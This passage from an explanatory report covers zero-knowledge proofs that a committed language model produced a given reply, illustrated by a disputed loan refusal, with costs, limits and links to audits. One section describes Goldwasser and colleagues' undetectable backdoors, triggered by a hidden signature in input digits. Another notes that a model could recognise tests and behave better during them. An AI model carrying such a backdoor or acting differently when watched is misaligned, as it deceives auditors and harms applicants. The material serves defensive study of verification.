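In *NanoZK*, the provider makes a separate proof for each layer, with commitments to the layer's input and output. The verifier checks that each layer's output commitment is the next layer's input commitment. Because the proofs are separate, several machines can prove different layers at once. The error probabilities add up across layers, but for 32 layers at a standard security level the total is only about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

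The provider can prove the whole reply at once, as in *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), instead of producing a separate proof for every word. Like a checker in a re-run, the prover can process the bank's text and the finished reply together, and then prove how each token followed.

Liang and colleagues list three ways to cheat in a system built from these parts: a false sumcheck, a false lookup, and opening one commitment to two values. The probability that cheating succeeds is at most the sum of the probabilities for each.

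### Replacing the verifier's challenges with a hash

The proof described so far requires the verifier to be present to send random challenges, which is inconvenient for the bank and of little use to the applicant. A record of the exchange would not convince a court, because the bank and the provider could have agreed on the challenges beforehand, as in the example with 37*Y* + 51.

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's challenges with the output of a hash function. The prover hashes the statement and everything it has sent so far, and uses the result as the next challenge:

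challenge = H(statement, all messages so far)

In the sumcheck example, the prover would hash the statement and 7*X* + 2, then reduce the result modulo 97 to get the challenge. It can't choose the polynomial to suit the challenge, because any change to the polynomial changes the challenge unpredictably. The finished proof is a file, so anyone who has it can recompute the hashes and repeat the verifier's checks, even years later.

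A prover working alone, however, can try as often as it likes. If each false proof had a 2% chance of passing, the prover would need about 50 attempts to get one accepted. The chance must therefore be so small that even a huge number of attempts is very unlikely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *ε*, a prover that computes *Q* hashes succeeds with probability at most about *Qε*. Solberg calculates *ε* as 2⁻¹⁰³, so a cheating provider that computed 2⁶⁰ hashes, about a billion billion, would have a chance of at most 2⁻⁴³, or one in about nine trillion.

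This calculation assumes that the hash function behaves like a source of fresh random numbers, an assumption cryptographers call the random-oracle model. But a real hash function is a fixed program that the prover can study and run. Cryptographers have constructed contrived protocols that are sound when a live verifier picks the challenges but accept false statements when a hash function picks them. These protocols were designed to exploit the hash and don't amount to an attack on an ordinary model's proof, but they show that soundness with a live verifier doesn't guarantee soundness with a hash.

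### Why proving costs far more than running

Most of the computation in a proof of inference goes to steps other than proving the matrix products. Once the model has multiplied two *n* × *n* matrices, the sumcheck adds only roughly *n*² operations, compared with *n*³ for the multiplication itself.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes four causes. One is that AI chips are built for fast arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while field elements have 31 to 64 bits in some systems and about 256 in others. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers in 32-bit pieces takes 64 small multiplications, and the computer must then take the remainder.

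The prover must also account for every intermediate value, including each activation and each lookup. The complete set of values that the prover must supply is called the witness. In ordinary inference, the server discards most of these values as soon as it uses them. For the 16,384-token input mentioned above, Solberg's prover commits to about 600 billion numbers, nearly 20 for every weight in the model. At four bytes each, they would fill 2.4 terabytes.

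Commitments take a lot of computation because the prover has to encode and hash all of this data, or combine it using elliptic curves. Xia and colleagues cite a system that took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to and prove a single list of 2²⁸ (about 270 million) numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. The provider can reuse one commitment to those weights but has to open it for every proof.

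Finally, all this data has to fit in memory or move in and out of it. Solberg's prover works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values it has no room to store.

In November 2026, Xia and colleagues published measurements of six provers. On one layer of a model with 7 billion weights, the prover zkLLM took 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens and 47.8 seconds for 2,048. Running the layer normally on the same machine would have been 341 and 249 times as fast, respectively. The table shows which parts of the work took the most time.

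| Prover | Task | Largest shares of proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One layer, 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments, 35.9%; computing the witness, about 32% |
| zkLLM | One layer, 2,048 tokens | Computing the witness, 44.0%; opening commitments, 25.5% |
| DeepProve | A model with 270 million weights, on a GPU | Sumcheck and lookups that the timers could not separate, 45–63%; making commitments, 18–25% |
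| VeriLoRA | One step of further training, 7 billion weights | Opening commitments, 46.7% at 64 tokens and 26.1% at 2,048; lookups, 27–39% |
| Expander | One block of a model | Sumcheck, 80–85% |
| ZKTorch | Part of one block | Making commitments, 56.3% |

No single step dominates across all the provers, so a chip that accelerated only one step would help some provers a lot and others hardly at all. The provers also differ in their cryptography and the tasks they performed, so the figures can't show which prover is best. The two zkLLM results come from only one or two runs each.

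In VeriLoRA, opening the commitments to the weights took about 11.5 seconds at every input length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the time to open the commitments to intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. A longer loan file therefore spreads the fixed time for the weights over more tokens, but its intermediate values take up a larger share of the time.

The amount of memory available limited what the provers could do. Moving data took at most 8% of the running time where Xia and colleagues could measure it, but DeepProve's use of the server's main memory rose from 60 GB for 64 tokens to 260 GB for 1,024. The model it was proving has 270 million weights, which would fit in about half a gigabyte.

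Better programming may not quickly reduce the computing time these proofs take. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that seemed likely to speed it up, but the total time fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0 because some of the changes slowed other steps. They see more promise in running models in integer formats that suit proofs, so that ordinary inference would produce the witness as a by-product.

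### The assumptions that remain

A proof removes the need to trust the provider's word or its hardware, but it still depends on some mathematical problems being hard. Every system described here assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Systems that use elliptic curves also assume that nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which here means working out how many times someone added a point on a curve to itself. A large quantum computer could solve it. If one existed, a court would need evidence that a proof that uses elliptic curves predated it. As far as anyone knows, commitments that rely only on hashes would resist such a computer.

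Some commitments need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from a secret number. Anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs. The prototype in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) generates its own parameters, which is adequate for measuring speed but not for convincing a bank that the proofs weren't forged. A real service would need a public ceremony in which many people contribute to the secret, so that it stays unknown as long as at least one of them destroys their part. Systems based on hashes don't need a trusted setup.

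The hash step requires the random-oracle assumption, and the software has to be correct. A mistake in the verifier, or in the equations it checks, can let a false statement through even if the mathematics is perfect. Xia and colleagues found that the version of zkLLM they tested did not tie the proof to the values of the weights, so altered weights still passed. A bank using that version could not have detected a substituted model.

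A bug in the prover is less dangerous to the bank, because a correct verifier will reject a false proof wherever it came from. But the bug could make proofs of correct computations fail, or leak the provider's weights.

Developers are beginning to check this software with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. FlashProve has a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one written in C++. The mathematical guarantee covers only the Lean verifier, though the two agreed on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match.

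*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) translates existing cryptographic code into Lean and uses AI systems to write the proofs of correctness. Lean checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI can't make a false theorem pass. Someone still has to check that each theorem describes what the code is supposed to do.

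## What proofs for language models cost and cover

The first proofs of inference were for models far smaller than the one that assessed the loan. In 2022, *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* presented what it called the first practical method for proving the output of a model that classifies full-size photographs. The model, MobileNet v2, included the right label among its top five guesses 79% of the time, and checking a proof took one to ten seconds. Earlier systems had handled only toy datasets, such as small images of handwritten digits.

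Cryptographic proofs were later extended to language models. zkLLM (2024) covered models with up to 13 billion weights. zkGPT (2025), DeepProve and NanoZK covered models roughly the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. VerInf and FlashProve were both applied to Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. The start-up Attestable, which announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026, used Google's Gemma 4 31B. Solberg tested Sable on models with about 30 billion weights.

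### Measured progress

Most of the figures for the older systems in this table come from a comparison by Xia and colleagues. The figure for VerInf's speed comes from Infobae, which reports Anthropic's account of another group's system.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet proofs (2022) | MobileNet v2 | — | Not applicable (images) | — | 1–10 s |
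| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | 2.6 | Under 200 kB | 2.4 s for a 7-billion-weight model |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | CPU server | About 1.5 | — | — |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2; Gemma 3 270M | CPU servers | 2.9; 1.4 | — | 1–3.7 s |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2 size | CPU, scaled to a GPU | Projected: 14 minutes per pass | About 83 kB | — |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | — | 0.02 | — | — |
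| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 GPU | 53–77 | 4.6–8.3 MB | — |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 GPU | About 110 | 18.8 MB | 17 s |

The speeds in these rows are not directly comparable, partly because Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. A fairer measure is speed multiplied by the number of weights used per token, in billions. This is about 33 for zkLLM, 1,400 for Sable, 1,600 for Attestable and 1,800 for FlashProve. By this measure, the three newest systems are roughly 40 to 55 times as fast as zkLLM, although some of that gain comes from newer GPUs.

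Even this measure can be misleading. Solberg also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token. Proving 4,096 tokens took 84.7 seconds, not much less than the 92.5 seconds for Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all of its weights for each token.

The proofs also cover different amounts of the computation. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and say that zkLLM covers only certain components of inference. Several of these researchers work for Lagrange Labs, the company that develops DeepProve, so they have an interest in the comparison. DeepProve and Sable cover every token of a reply, while FlashProve's main benchmark checked one token per request. Unlike Sable's proofs, FlashProve's hide the model's weights.

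The speeds also depend on batching and the number of machines. Attestable's figure of 53 tokens per second is for one request at a time, while FlashProve reached its speed by proving 24 requests together. DeepProve's figures are for single machines, and its developers report 1,855 tokens per minute, or about 31 per second, when they spread the work over many machines.

Some of the figures are much weaker evidence than others. Wang measured complete blocks only up to a width of 128, where one block took 94.2 seconds on a CPU, but GPT-2's blocks have a width of 768. The 14 minutes in the table comes from a projection that each of GPT-2's 12 blocks would take 68 seconds on a GPU.

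Attestable calls its results alpha, or very early, and has not published its code. A post by noze reports that the company lists a window of about 16,000 tokens and integer versions of the matrix multiplications as temporary limits. The same post mentions a preprint that claims 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one processor core but describes no experiment.

### The estimate of 18 days

An older estimate put the time needed to prove a 2,000-token reply at 18 days. It probably started from zkLLM's time for its largest model, 803 seconds, and charged that once for every token:

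2,000 × 803 seconds = 1,606,000 seconds ≈ 18.6 days

A zkLLM proof covers one pass through the model, and each new token requires another pass. A provider that proved every pass separately would need 2,000 proofs for a 2,000-token response.

Proving each token of a 2,000-token reply separately would mostly repeat work, because the proof for the last token would cover the first 1,999 again. In models of this kind, the values at each position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it, so one pass over the finished text gives the same scores as 2,000 separate passes. This is why later systems such as DeepProve can prove a whole reply at once.

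zkLLM's 803 seconds already covered 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds for each. At that rate 2,000 tokens would take 13 minutes, plus the cost of proving how the model chose each one. At FlashProve's reported speed they would take about 18 seconds, though one FlashProve proof can't cover that many tokens.

Most of the apparent improvement, a factor of about 2,000, came from no longer counting a full proof for each token. Faster provers and hardware account for a factor of about 43.

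### FlashProve's reported performance

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released the code on November 2, 2026. They tested it on a version of Maverick that a third party had quantised to 4 bits. Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face under Meta's licence and repeat the test.

The provider spends about 39 minutes preparing a commitment to the weights, which customers download once as a 6.5 MB file. The provider then makes a proof for each request. According to Help Net Security, a server with one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores proves about 110 tokens per second. The GPU needs only 80 GB of memory because the prover moves the weights through it in segments about the size of a layer, but the server also needs about 290 GB of main memory.

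A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB. An applicant's lawyer could check it without a GPU, in 21 seconds on one processor thread or 17 seconds on 24.

Solberg gives the limit for one commitment as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. The limit probably exists because each batch uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. At the reported speed, a single H100 would reach the limit in nearly five years, but 1,000 H100s sharing a commitment would reach it in under two days.

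The provider would then have to publish a new commitment. Because a hiding commitment reveals nothing about its contents, customers could not tell from the new one whether the weights had changed. The provider would have to prove separately that they had not.

Anthropic compared the prover with vLLM, a widely used inference program, running Maverick on eight H100s with 8-bit numbers. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time per token as vLLM across the tests, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

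The baseline was prompt processing, in which the model reads many tokens at once. The ratio implies that each GPU read about 8,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. This baseline is reasonable for the bank because a loan request is mostly input. The ratio would be lower for a short question with a long answer, since writing a token usually takes more GPU time than reading one.

All these figures are the developer's own. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint about a rival system, lists Anthropic's technical report as not peer reviewed. No independent measurement seems to have appeared in the weeks after the release, though the public code makes one possible. Ticong notes that the repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artifact and that Anthropic has announced no plan to add it to its commercial Claude services.

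### Gaps in the machine-checked security proofs

FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that their protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. These proofs are unusually strong evidence for a new cryptographic system, but the only running program they cover is the slow verifier. Anthropic provides an interactive visualiser to help outsiders check the Lean statements by hand.

The provider takes some risk too. The prover has no formal guarantee, so a bug in it could leak the weights. According to Song, the Lean proofs establish zero knowledge only for single requests, not yet for batches. The reported speed depends on batches of 24, so a provider running at that speed has less assurance that its weights stay secret.

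### What one FlashProve proof covers

The system handles at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Many loan files would be too long, because the bank's instructions, the application, the credit record and the reply would all have to fit within that limit. The system also works only with mixture-of-experts models.

Other systems can handle longer inputs. Sable has proved a single sequence of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds, so the same number of tokens took 57% longer as one sequence. The difference comes from attention, the step in which each token draws on the earlier ones. The work for this step grows with the square of the sequence length, and at 16,384 tokens it made up about half of the total.

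By default, FlashProve checks a single token, the model's most probable next token after the text in the window. If the bank's instructions make the model begin its reply with "approve" or "refuse", that token is the recommendation, so the proof covers the recommendation but not the explanation that follows.

Suppose the model instead writes 200 tokens of reasoning and then "refuse". The default proof would show that "refuse" follows from the application and the reasoning, but not that the model wrote the reasoning. An employee could have inserted a damaging paragraph into it, and the genuine model might well recommend refusal as a result.

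An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply. Ticong reports that this made no measurable difference to speed. But the setting's rule is looser and accepts some tokens that were not the model's first choice. If "approve" and "refuse" had nearly equal scores, it might accept either.

Solberg points out that a shortened reply also passes, because FlashProve doesn't check where the reply should have ended. It doesn't check random token choices either, so the provider has to use the most probable token every time.

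### Ordinary replies do not match the integer model

The proof applies to an integer version of Maverick, but commercial services normally use floating-point numbers. FlashProve's developers took 192 replies produced by ordinary floating-point inference and compared each token with the integer model's top-ranked token. None of the replies matched at every position.

The developers scored these replies without making full cryptographic proofs. The result shows that a provider can't serve customers in the usual way and expect to prove the exact replies later, though it doesn't suggest that anyone substituted a model.

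Small differences are enough to cause this. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original disagreed about the most probable token at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. If the lower rate applied independently to each token of a 100-token reply, the whole reply would match with probability

(1 − 0.068)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

or about once in 1,100 attempts. A model is probably more certain about its own text than about Wikipedia's, so the real chance may be higher, but long replies would still rarely match.

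A provider could avoid the problem by serving the integer model to customers in the first place. Whether they would accept it depends on how accurate it is. FlashProve's developers ran no tests of how well their version performs tasks, but Solberg did for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Version | Same top token as the 16-bit model | General-knowledge exam (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | — | 83.2% | 88.6% |
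| Common 8-bit format (FP8) | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Sable's integer version | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The integer version often produced a different word, but its answers were usually of similar quality. The loss is small, though larger than the ordinary 8-bit version's, and would matter most in borderline cases.

More precision would increase the proving time. By one measure of how well the model predicts text, Solberg traced 37% of the loss to the 8-bit numbers that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. Raising them to 12 bits would multiply the proving time by an estimated 1.3 for 4,096 tokens and 1.68 for 16,384.

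### Proving the floating-point run

Song objects that an integer version of a model is made for the proof and is not the model customers use. FlashProve-Next leaves ordinary inference unchanged. The provider records intermediate values while it serves the reply and commits to them. It later proves a random sample of the steps, allowing each to differ from the exact result within a permitted rounding error.

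Sampling makes the guarantee much weaker for an individual decision. Under the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the reply's tokens, and still pass the check. The check would catch a provider that used a cheaper model for the whole reply, but it would not protect the applicant against someone who changed one word from "approve" to "refuse".

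The provider could tighten the limit to 10% with about 6.6 times as much proving work. A one-word change to a 200-token reply could still pass, because it alters only 0.5% of the reply.

The approach is also slow. On Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights, one proof took about 570 seconds, while the reply itself took 5.5 seconds. Song therefore suggests proving at most 1% of replies. The system in *Seal, Then Sample* also relies on sampling. According to Song, that system took 1,259 seconds to prove 5 of the 163 blocks of Llama-2-70B, and it proves a fixed-point version of the model.

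### The cost of proving every request

If proving a request takes *k* times the GPU time of processing it, and the provider proves a share *p* of its requests, its GPU bill rises by a factor of

1 + *kp*

With FlashProve's figures, *k* is between 72 and 94. Proving every request would multiply the bill for prompt processing by 73 to 95. Proving 1% of requests would add 72–94% to the bill, and proving one in 1,000 would add 7–9%.

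The first option looks unrealistic at present for a large provider. A provider that processes a trillion tokens a day would need about 105,000 H100s for the proofs alone, compared with 1,100 to 1,500 to process the same text as input.

If the bank sent 10,000 loan files a day, each filling the 1,024-token window, one H100 running around the clock could generate proofs for about 9,300 of them. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, proofs for all 10,000 would cost about $78 a day, or less than one cent per applicant. Processing the same files without proofs would cost about $1 a day.

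The proofs would also take up 188 GB a day, or nearly 70 TB a year, and checking all of them would keep two or three processor cores constantly busy. Even so, a regulator could reasonably ask for a proof of every decision in a narrow, high-stakes use such as lending, if the provider could serve a suitable model.

The overhead of proving may fall. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research workshop, reports that several groups have been narrowing the gap between proving and ordinary inference over the past two years, and describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. For now, the largest published tests use open models, and the fastest prover for Maverick still adds at least a 70-fold overhead.

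### The cost of proving one disputed decision

A provider could instead wait until someone complains. At 111 tokens per second, the applicant's 1,024-token request would account for

1,024 / 111 ≈ 9.2 seconds

of one H100's time. At $3 an hour this is less than a cent.

That figure is an average over a batch. A full batch of 24,576 tokens takes about 221 seconds, so the applicant's proof might not be ready after nine. A request proved alone can't share the fixed work of a batch, such as loading the weights into the GPU, so it would probably use more than nine seconds of GPU time. It shouldn't need more than 221 seconds, because the provider could fill the other 23 places in the batch with dummy requests. That much GPU time would cost about 18 cents.

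A proof for a longer file would also be affordable. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. At the same hourly price, the 16,384-token proof would cost about 28 cents. However, Sable suits only models with public weights.

Either sum is trivial beside the cost of a lawyer's letter. Unlike a random check, a proof on demand also concerns the applicant's own decision. But the provider can't make a useful proof after a complaint unless several things were already in place on the day of the refusal:

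- The provider had published its commitment to the weights, and a public registry has kept it.
- The provider still has those weights and the random values that hide them in the commitment.
- The provider used the provable integer version of the model for her request, with deterministic output.
- The bank saved the exact input and reply, and the provider signed a receipt for both. Otherwise the provider could prove a result for some other text.
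- The request fitted within the window, and the word that decided her case is at a position the proof checks.
- A contract or law obliges the provider to produce a proof by a deadline.

The provider doesn't have to store the billions of intermediate values from the original run. Integer arithmetic gives the same values every time, so the provider can recompute them months later.

If the provider doesn't deliver a proof by the deadline, the bank will want to treat that as evidence that something went wrong, which is fair only if honest runs almost never fail. Solberg searched about 297,000 tokens of Wikipedia text for inputs that would force an honest provider to abort, and found none with any of three models. The search covered only text given to the models, not text they generated.

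## What a proof of inference leaves out, and how it can be joined to an audit

Lawyers and computer scientists suggested using cryptographic proofs to check automated decisions years before anyone could prove the output of a large language model. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that an organisation can keep its decision rule secret and still prove that it applied the same rule to everyone. They call this procedural regularity. The organisation must fix the rule before knowing whom it will affect, use it for every decision, and be able to reproduce each result from the rule and the inputs. If the rule involves chance, no interested party may control the random numbers.

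### One secret rule for everyone

In the loan case, the bank would publish a commitment, *A*, to its lending rule before receiving any applications. For each applicant it would then publish a commitment *B* to her data and a commitment *C* to the decision, with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in *A*, applied to the data in *B*, gives the decision in *C*. If the proofs for 100 applicants all refer to the same *A*, the bank used the same rule for all 100. Outsiders learn neither the rule nor anyone's data. If an applicant sues, a judge can order the bank to open the commitments.

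Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the rule would achieve less. The applicant could read it and still not know whether the bank had used it in her case. Publication can also help people game a rule, such as the one a tax authority uses to choose whom to audit.

Kroll and colleagues' main example is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which grants 50,000 visas a year. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw and get the same winners. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and the 2012 lottery had announced incorrect results because of programming errors. Kroll and colleagues propose that the State Department commit to its software and to the applications, then prove that the announced winners follow from them. The random seed would combine numbers from several sources, possibly including one that each applicant writes on the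 form. A loan applicant could contribute to the seed in the same way, which would make it hard for the bank or the provider to pick a seed that produces a refusal.

Officials could still cheat by adding fictitious entries to the lottery and giving any places those entries won to people they favoured. The proof would be valid, because the software would have treated every entry correctly.

The main objection to procedural regularity is that an organisation can apply an unjust rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues accept this, and say that showing a rule to be good policy is a separate task. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) replies that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. If past discrimination has left one ethnic group with shorter credit histories, for example,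 a rule that rewards long histories will refuse that group more often even though it applies identically to everyone, and someone has to examine the outcomes to discover this.

They also disagree about what an organisation may do with an audit's results. Kroll and colleagues think the Supreme Court's ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano* may prevent an organisation from correcting a biased process after seeing whom it disadvantages. Kim reads the ruling more narrowly, as protecting identifiable people from being treated worse because of their race, and argues that an organisation may still change its process for future cases. Auditing a model before the bank starts using it largely avoids this dispute.

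A language model also makes consistency less valuable. A written rule such as "refuse anyone who earns less than 3,000 a month" treats people with the same income alike, but a model with fixed weights and instructions may approve one application and refuse another that differs only in its wording. The bank could prove that it used the same model for both applicants, but the second would still have been refused because of how the application was worded.

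### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the applicant obtains a valid proof, from a system such as FlashProve, that the committed model recommended refusing her loan. The proof would be equally valid whether the clerk had typed her income as 4,200 or 2,400. The bank could require payslips with the employer's digital signature and include a check of that signature in the proof. This would catch the clerk's mistake but not a mistake the employer made on the payslip.

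The proof also covers only the text named in its statement. The model's input may have included the provider's own instructions, the bank's instructions, the retrieved documents and the application. If the statement includes all four and the verifier can read them, none of the instructions are hidden. If the provider keeps its instructions behind a commitment, the verifier learns only that some fixed text was there. If the provider reuses the same commitment for the same text, the verifier can compare commitments between customers to see whether they all got the same instructions.

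For example, Anthropic originally planned to rewrite the prompts in some Fable 5 requests, which would have changed the input but not the model's weights. A proof for the customer's exact text would normally have exposed the rewriting, but the provider could still have passed verification if the proof allowed it to insert secret text.

Retrieved documents raise a similar problem. A proof can show that the model read a particular credit record, but not that the record belonged to the applicant or that the bank's software hadn't left out a more favourable one.

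Someone must also vouch that the commitment belongs to the named model. Ticong notes that a customer who gets the commitment's identifier only from the service being examined cannot independently identify the model. A bank that buys through a reseller can get the identifier from the developer instead. If the developer is also the provider, the commitment shows only that the weights have stayed the same.

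The proof also does not show that the model's output caused the decision. A loan officer could follow every recommendation to refuse applicants from one group but overrule half of the recommended refusals for another, and the proof for each recommendation would still be valid. The bank could also submit an application five times with slightly different instructions and keep only the refusal. Numbered receipts from the provider would reveal the other four attempts.

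A proof made only after a complaint also can't show that the committed model produced the reply at the time, only that the provider has a model capable of producing it (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*). If the computation is deterministic, this hardly matters to the applicant, because she received the answer the committed model would have given her. It matters more to other customers. If a cheap substitute gives the same answer as the committed model 95% of the time, any one random challenge has a 95% chance of missing it, but fifty would all miss it only about 8% of the time.

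Finally, the model may be inaccurate or unfair even when the proof is valid. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary software, where a proof that a program matches its specification does not show whether the specification is lawful.

### Flaws that full access may not reveal

Examining the weights can fail to settle the last question, as Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is a planted flaw that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger.

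In one construction, whoever trains the model adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input, such as the last digits of several figures. When the signature is valid, the model changes its answer. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so an auditor who tests the model from outside has practically no chance of finding an input that triggers the change. A corrupt employee with the key could sell loan approvals.

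An auditor who could read the program might notice that check. But for some simple types of model, Goldwasser and her colleagues built backdoors that nobody can detect even with the weights and the training data, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In one case the attacker trains the model exactly as instructed and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. They did not prove the same for large language models, but auditors have no reliable way to rule out a backdoor in those either.

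A proof of inference offers no protection against the backdoor, because the committed model really does approve the loan when the application contains the trigger. A proof of training could prevent the attack that tampers with the random numbers, if the trainer had to use numbers that nobody could choose.

### Joining the proof to an audit

Audits have a gap that proofs can close. An outside evaluator currently has no way to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers receive, as Help Net Security notes. The provider and the auditor could fix this as follows:

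1. The provider publishes a commitment *c* to the weights.
2. The auditor then chooses the test cases and sends them, with the bank's instructions. The provider returns each answer with a proof that the weights in *c* produced it.
3. The auditor checks the proofs, calculates the result and signs a certificate:

certificate = Sign(*k*, *c*, H(procedure), H(instructions), H(test cases), result, date)

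where *k* is the auditor's private key.

4. When the bank sends a real application, the provider returns the reply with a proof that refers to the same *c*, procedure and instructions.
5. The applicant's lawyer checks the auditor's signature and the proof, and confirms that the commitment and the two hashes match.

The auditor never needs the weights. The attestable audits described earlier make the same link with a signature from trusted hardware, so they require trust in the chip maker. This version relies instead on the cryptography and the verifier's software.

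Joining the proof to the audit stops the provider from passing the audit with one model and serving another, and from changing answers during the audit. In the earlier example, a company could hide an excessive gap between men and women by altering 42 of 2,740 answers. With the two joined, it would have no valid proofs for the altered answers.

The provider has to commit to a model before it sees the test cases, or it could train one to do well on them. South and colleagues warn that a developer could overfit a model to a benchmark and then serve that same model, which would pass every check. Choosing new cases after the commitment prevents memorisation, but a model could still learn to recognise the style of a test and behave better when it sees one.

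A provider could also commit to many slightly different models and show customers only the certificate for one that passed by chance. If 20 versions all exceed the permitted gap but each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The registry should therefore record every audit that begins, including those that fail.

The cost need not be high. At FlashProve's reported speed, one H100 could generate proofs for 2,740 test cases of 1,024 tokens each in about seven hours, which would cost about $21 at $3 an hour. Checking the proofs on one processor thread would take about 16 hours. The conditions for proving a disputed decision, such as serving the integer version of the model, would also apply.

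Because the commitment remains valid after the audit, an auditor can also test an old model later. If journalists discover next year that the bank's model penalises applicants with foreign qualifications, an auditor could design a new test and require proof that the results came from the same weights, as long as the provider has kept them. South and colleagues suggest that civil liberties groups might request such audits.

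Adding proofs to an audit does not remove the limits of sampling. The certificate shows the applicant how the model performed on other people's cases, and the proof shows that the same model handled hers, but neither shows that it handled hers correctly. Each update to the weights also requires a new commitment and, strictly, a new audit, because the old results may not apply to the changed model.

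### Proofs of accuracy and fairness

A provider can also prove the audit result itself. South and colleagues built a general tool that converts a trained model into a form suitable for proofs, then proves its outputs on a test set. The last column of the table shows their time for one output multiplied by the 2,740 cases in the earlier audit.

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Time to check it | Time to prove 2,740 outputs |
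|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 5 minutes |
| Small neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 minutes |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 2.4 hours |
| LSTM (an older type of text model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 27 hours |
| nanoGPT (a tiny language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 88 days |

Each output of the two text models is a single token. The nanoGPT proof also needed a 219 GB file of setup data. The tool was therefore far too slow for language models in 2024, but it was practical for a conventional credit score that combines a few dozen factors.

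The provider has to decide how much of the result to reveal. It can publish every answer with its proof, which lets others look for problems the original test did not cover but may help a competitor copy the model. Or it can prove only the final score, which takes extra computation and requires someone to inspect the scoring code.

A single accuracy score can hide a high error rate in one group. A model that is right for 776 of 800 men and 150 of 200 women is 92.6% accurate overall, but wrong for a quarter of the women. A regulator should specify the groups and the measures before the test, so that the provider can't choose the most flattering figure.

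The choice of test data matters just as much. Developers can train on a public test set, and a score on a secret one means little if nobody knows what it contains. South and colleagues suggest that a regulator could keep a private test set and publish its hash, which would let the regulator compare several models on the same questions. The provider could also prove facts about a secret set, such as the share of applicants from each ethnic group, without releasing it.

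Some proofs concern one person instead of a test set. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a lender proving that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if her gender were reversed. The lender runs the model twice inside the proof and shows that the two results match. FairProof, a 2024 system for small neural networks, goes further and certifies that a model treats a given applicant and people similar to her alike, including those who differ in a protected characteristic such as sex. Such proofs come closer to what a refused applicant wants than any average does, but her postcode or another detail linked to ethnicity could still count against her.

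OATH, also from 2024, deals with gaps between groups in a model's decisions. It adds a later check that the certified model answered customers' queries, so it covers both the audit and the inference.

ZKAUDIT also covers training. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, it lets developers prove how they trained a model and what properties the training data had, without revealing the data or the weights. An auditor could use it to look for copyrighted material or signs of censorship. It has handled the image classifier MobileNet v2 and a recommendation model, both much smaller and simpler to train than a leading language model.

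Scaramuzza and colleagues' own framework, ZKMLOps, is designed for running such audits repeatedly with different proof tools. It covers four stages, from preparing the data to monitoring the model in use. They applied it to an audit of financial risk models and found that it added a stable amount of work to each proof, which became negligible as the models grew. The proofs are evidence for an auditor, who still has to decide whether the company has complied with the law.

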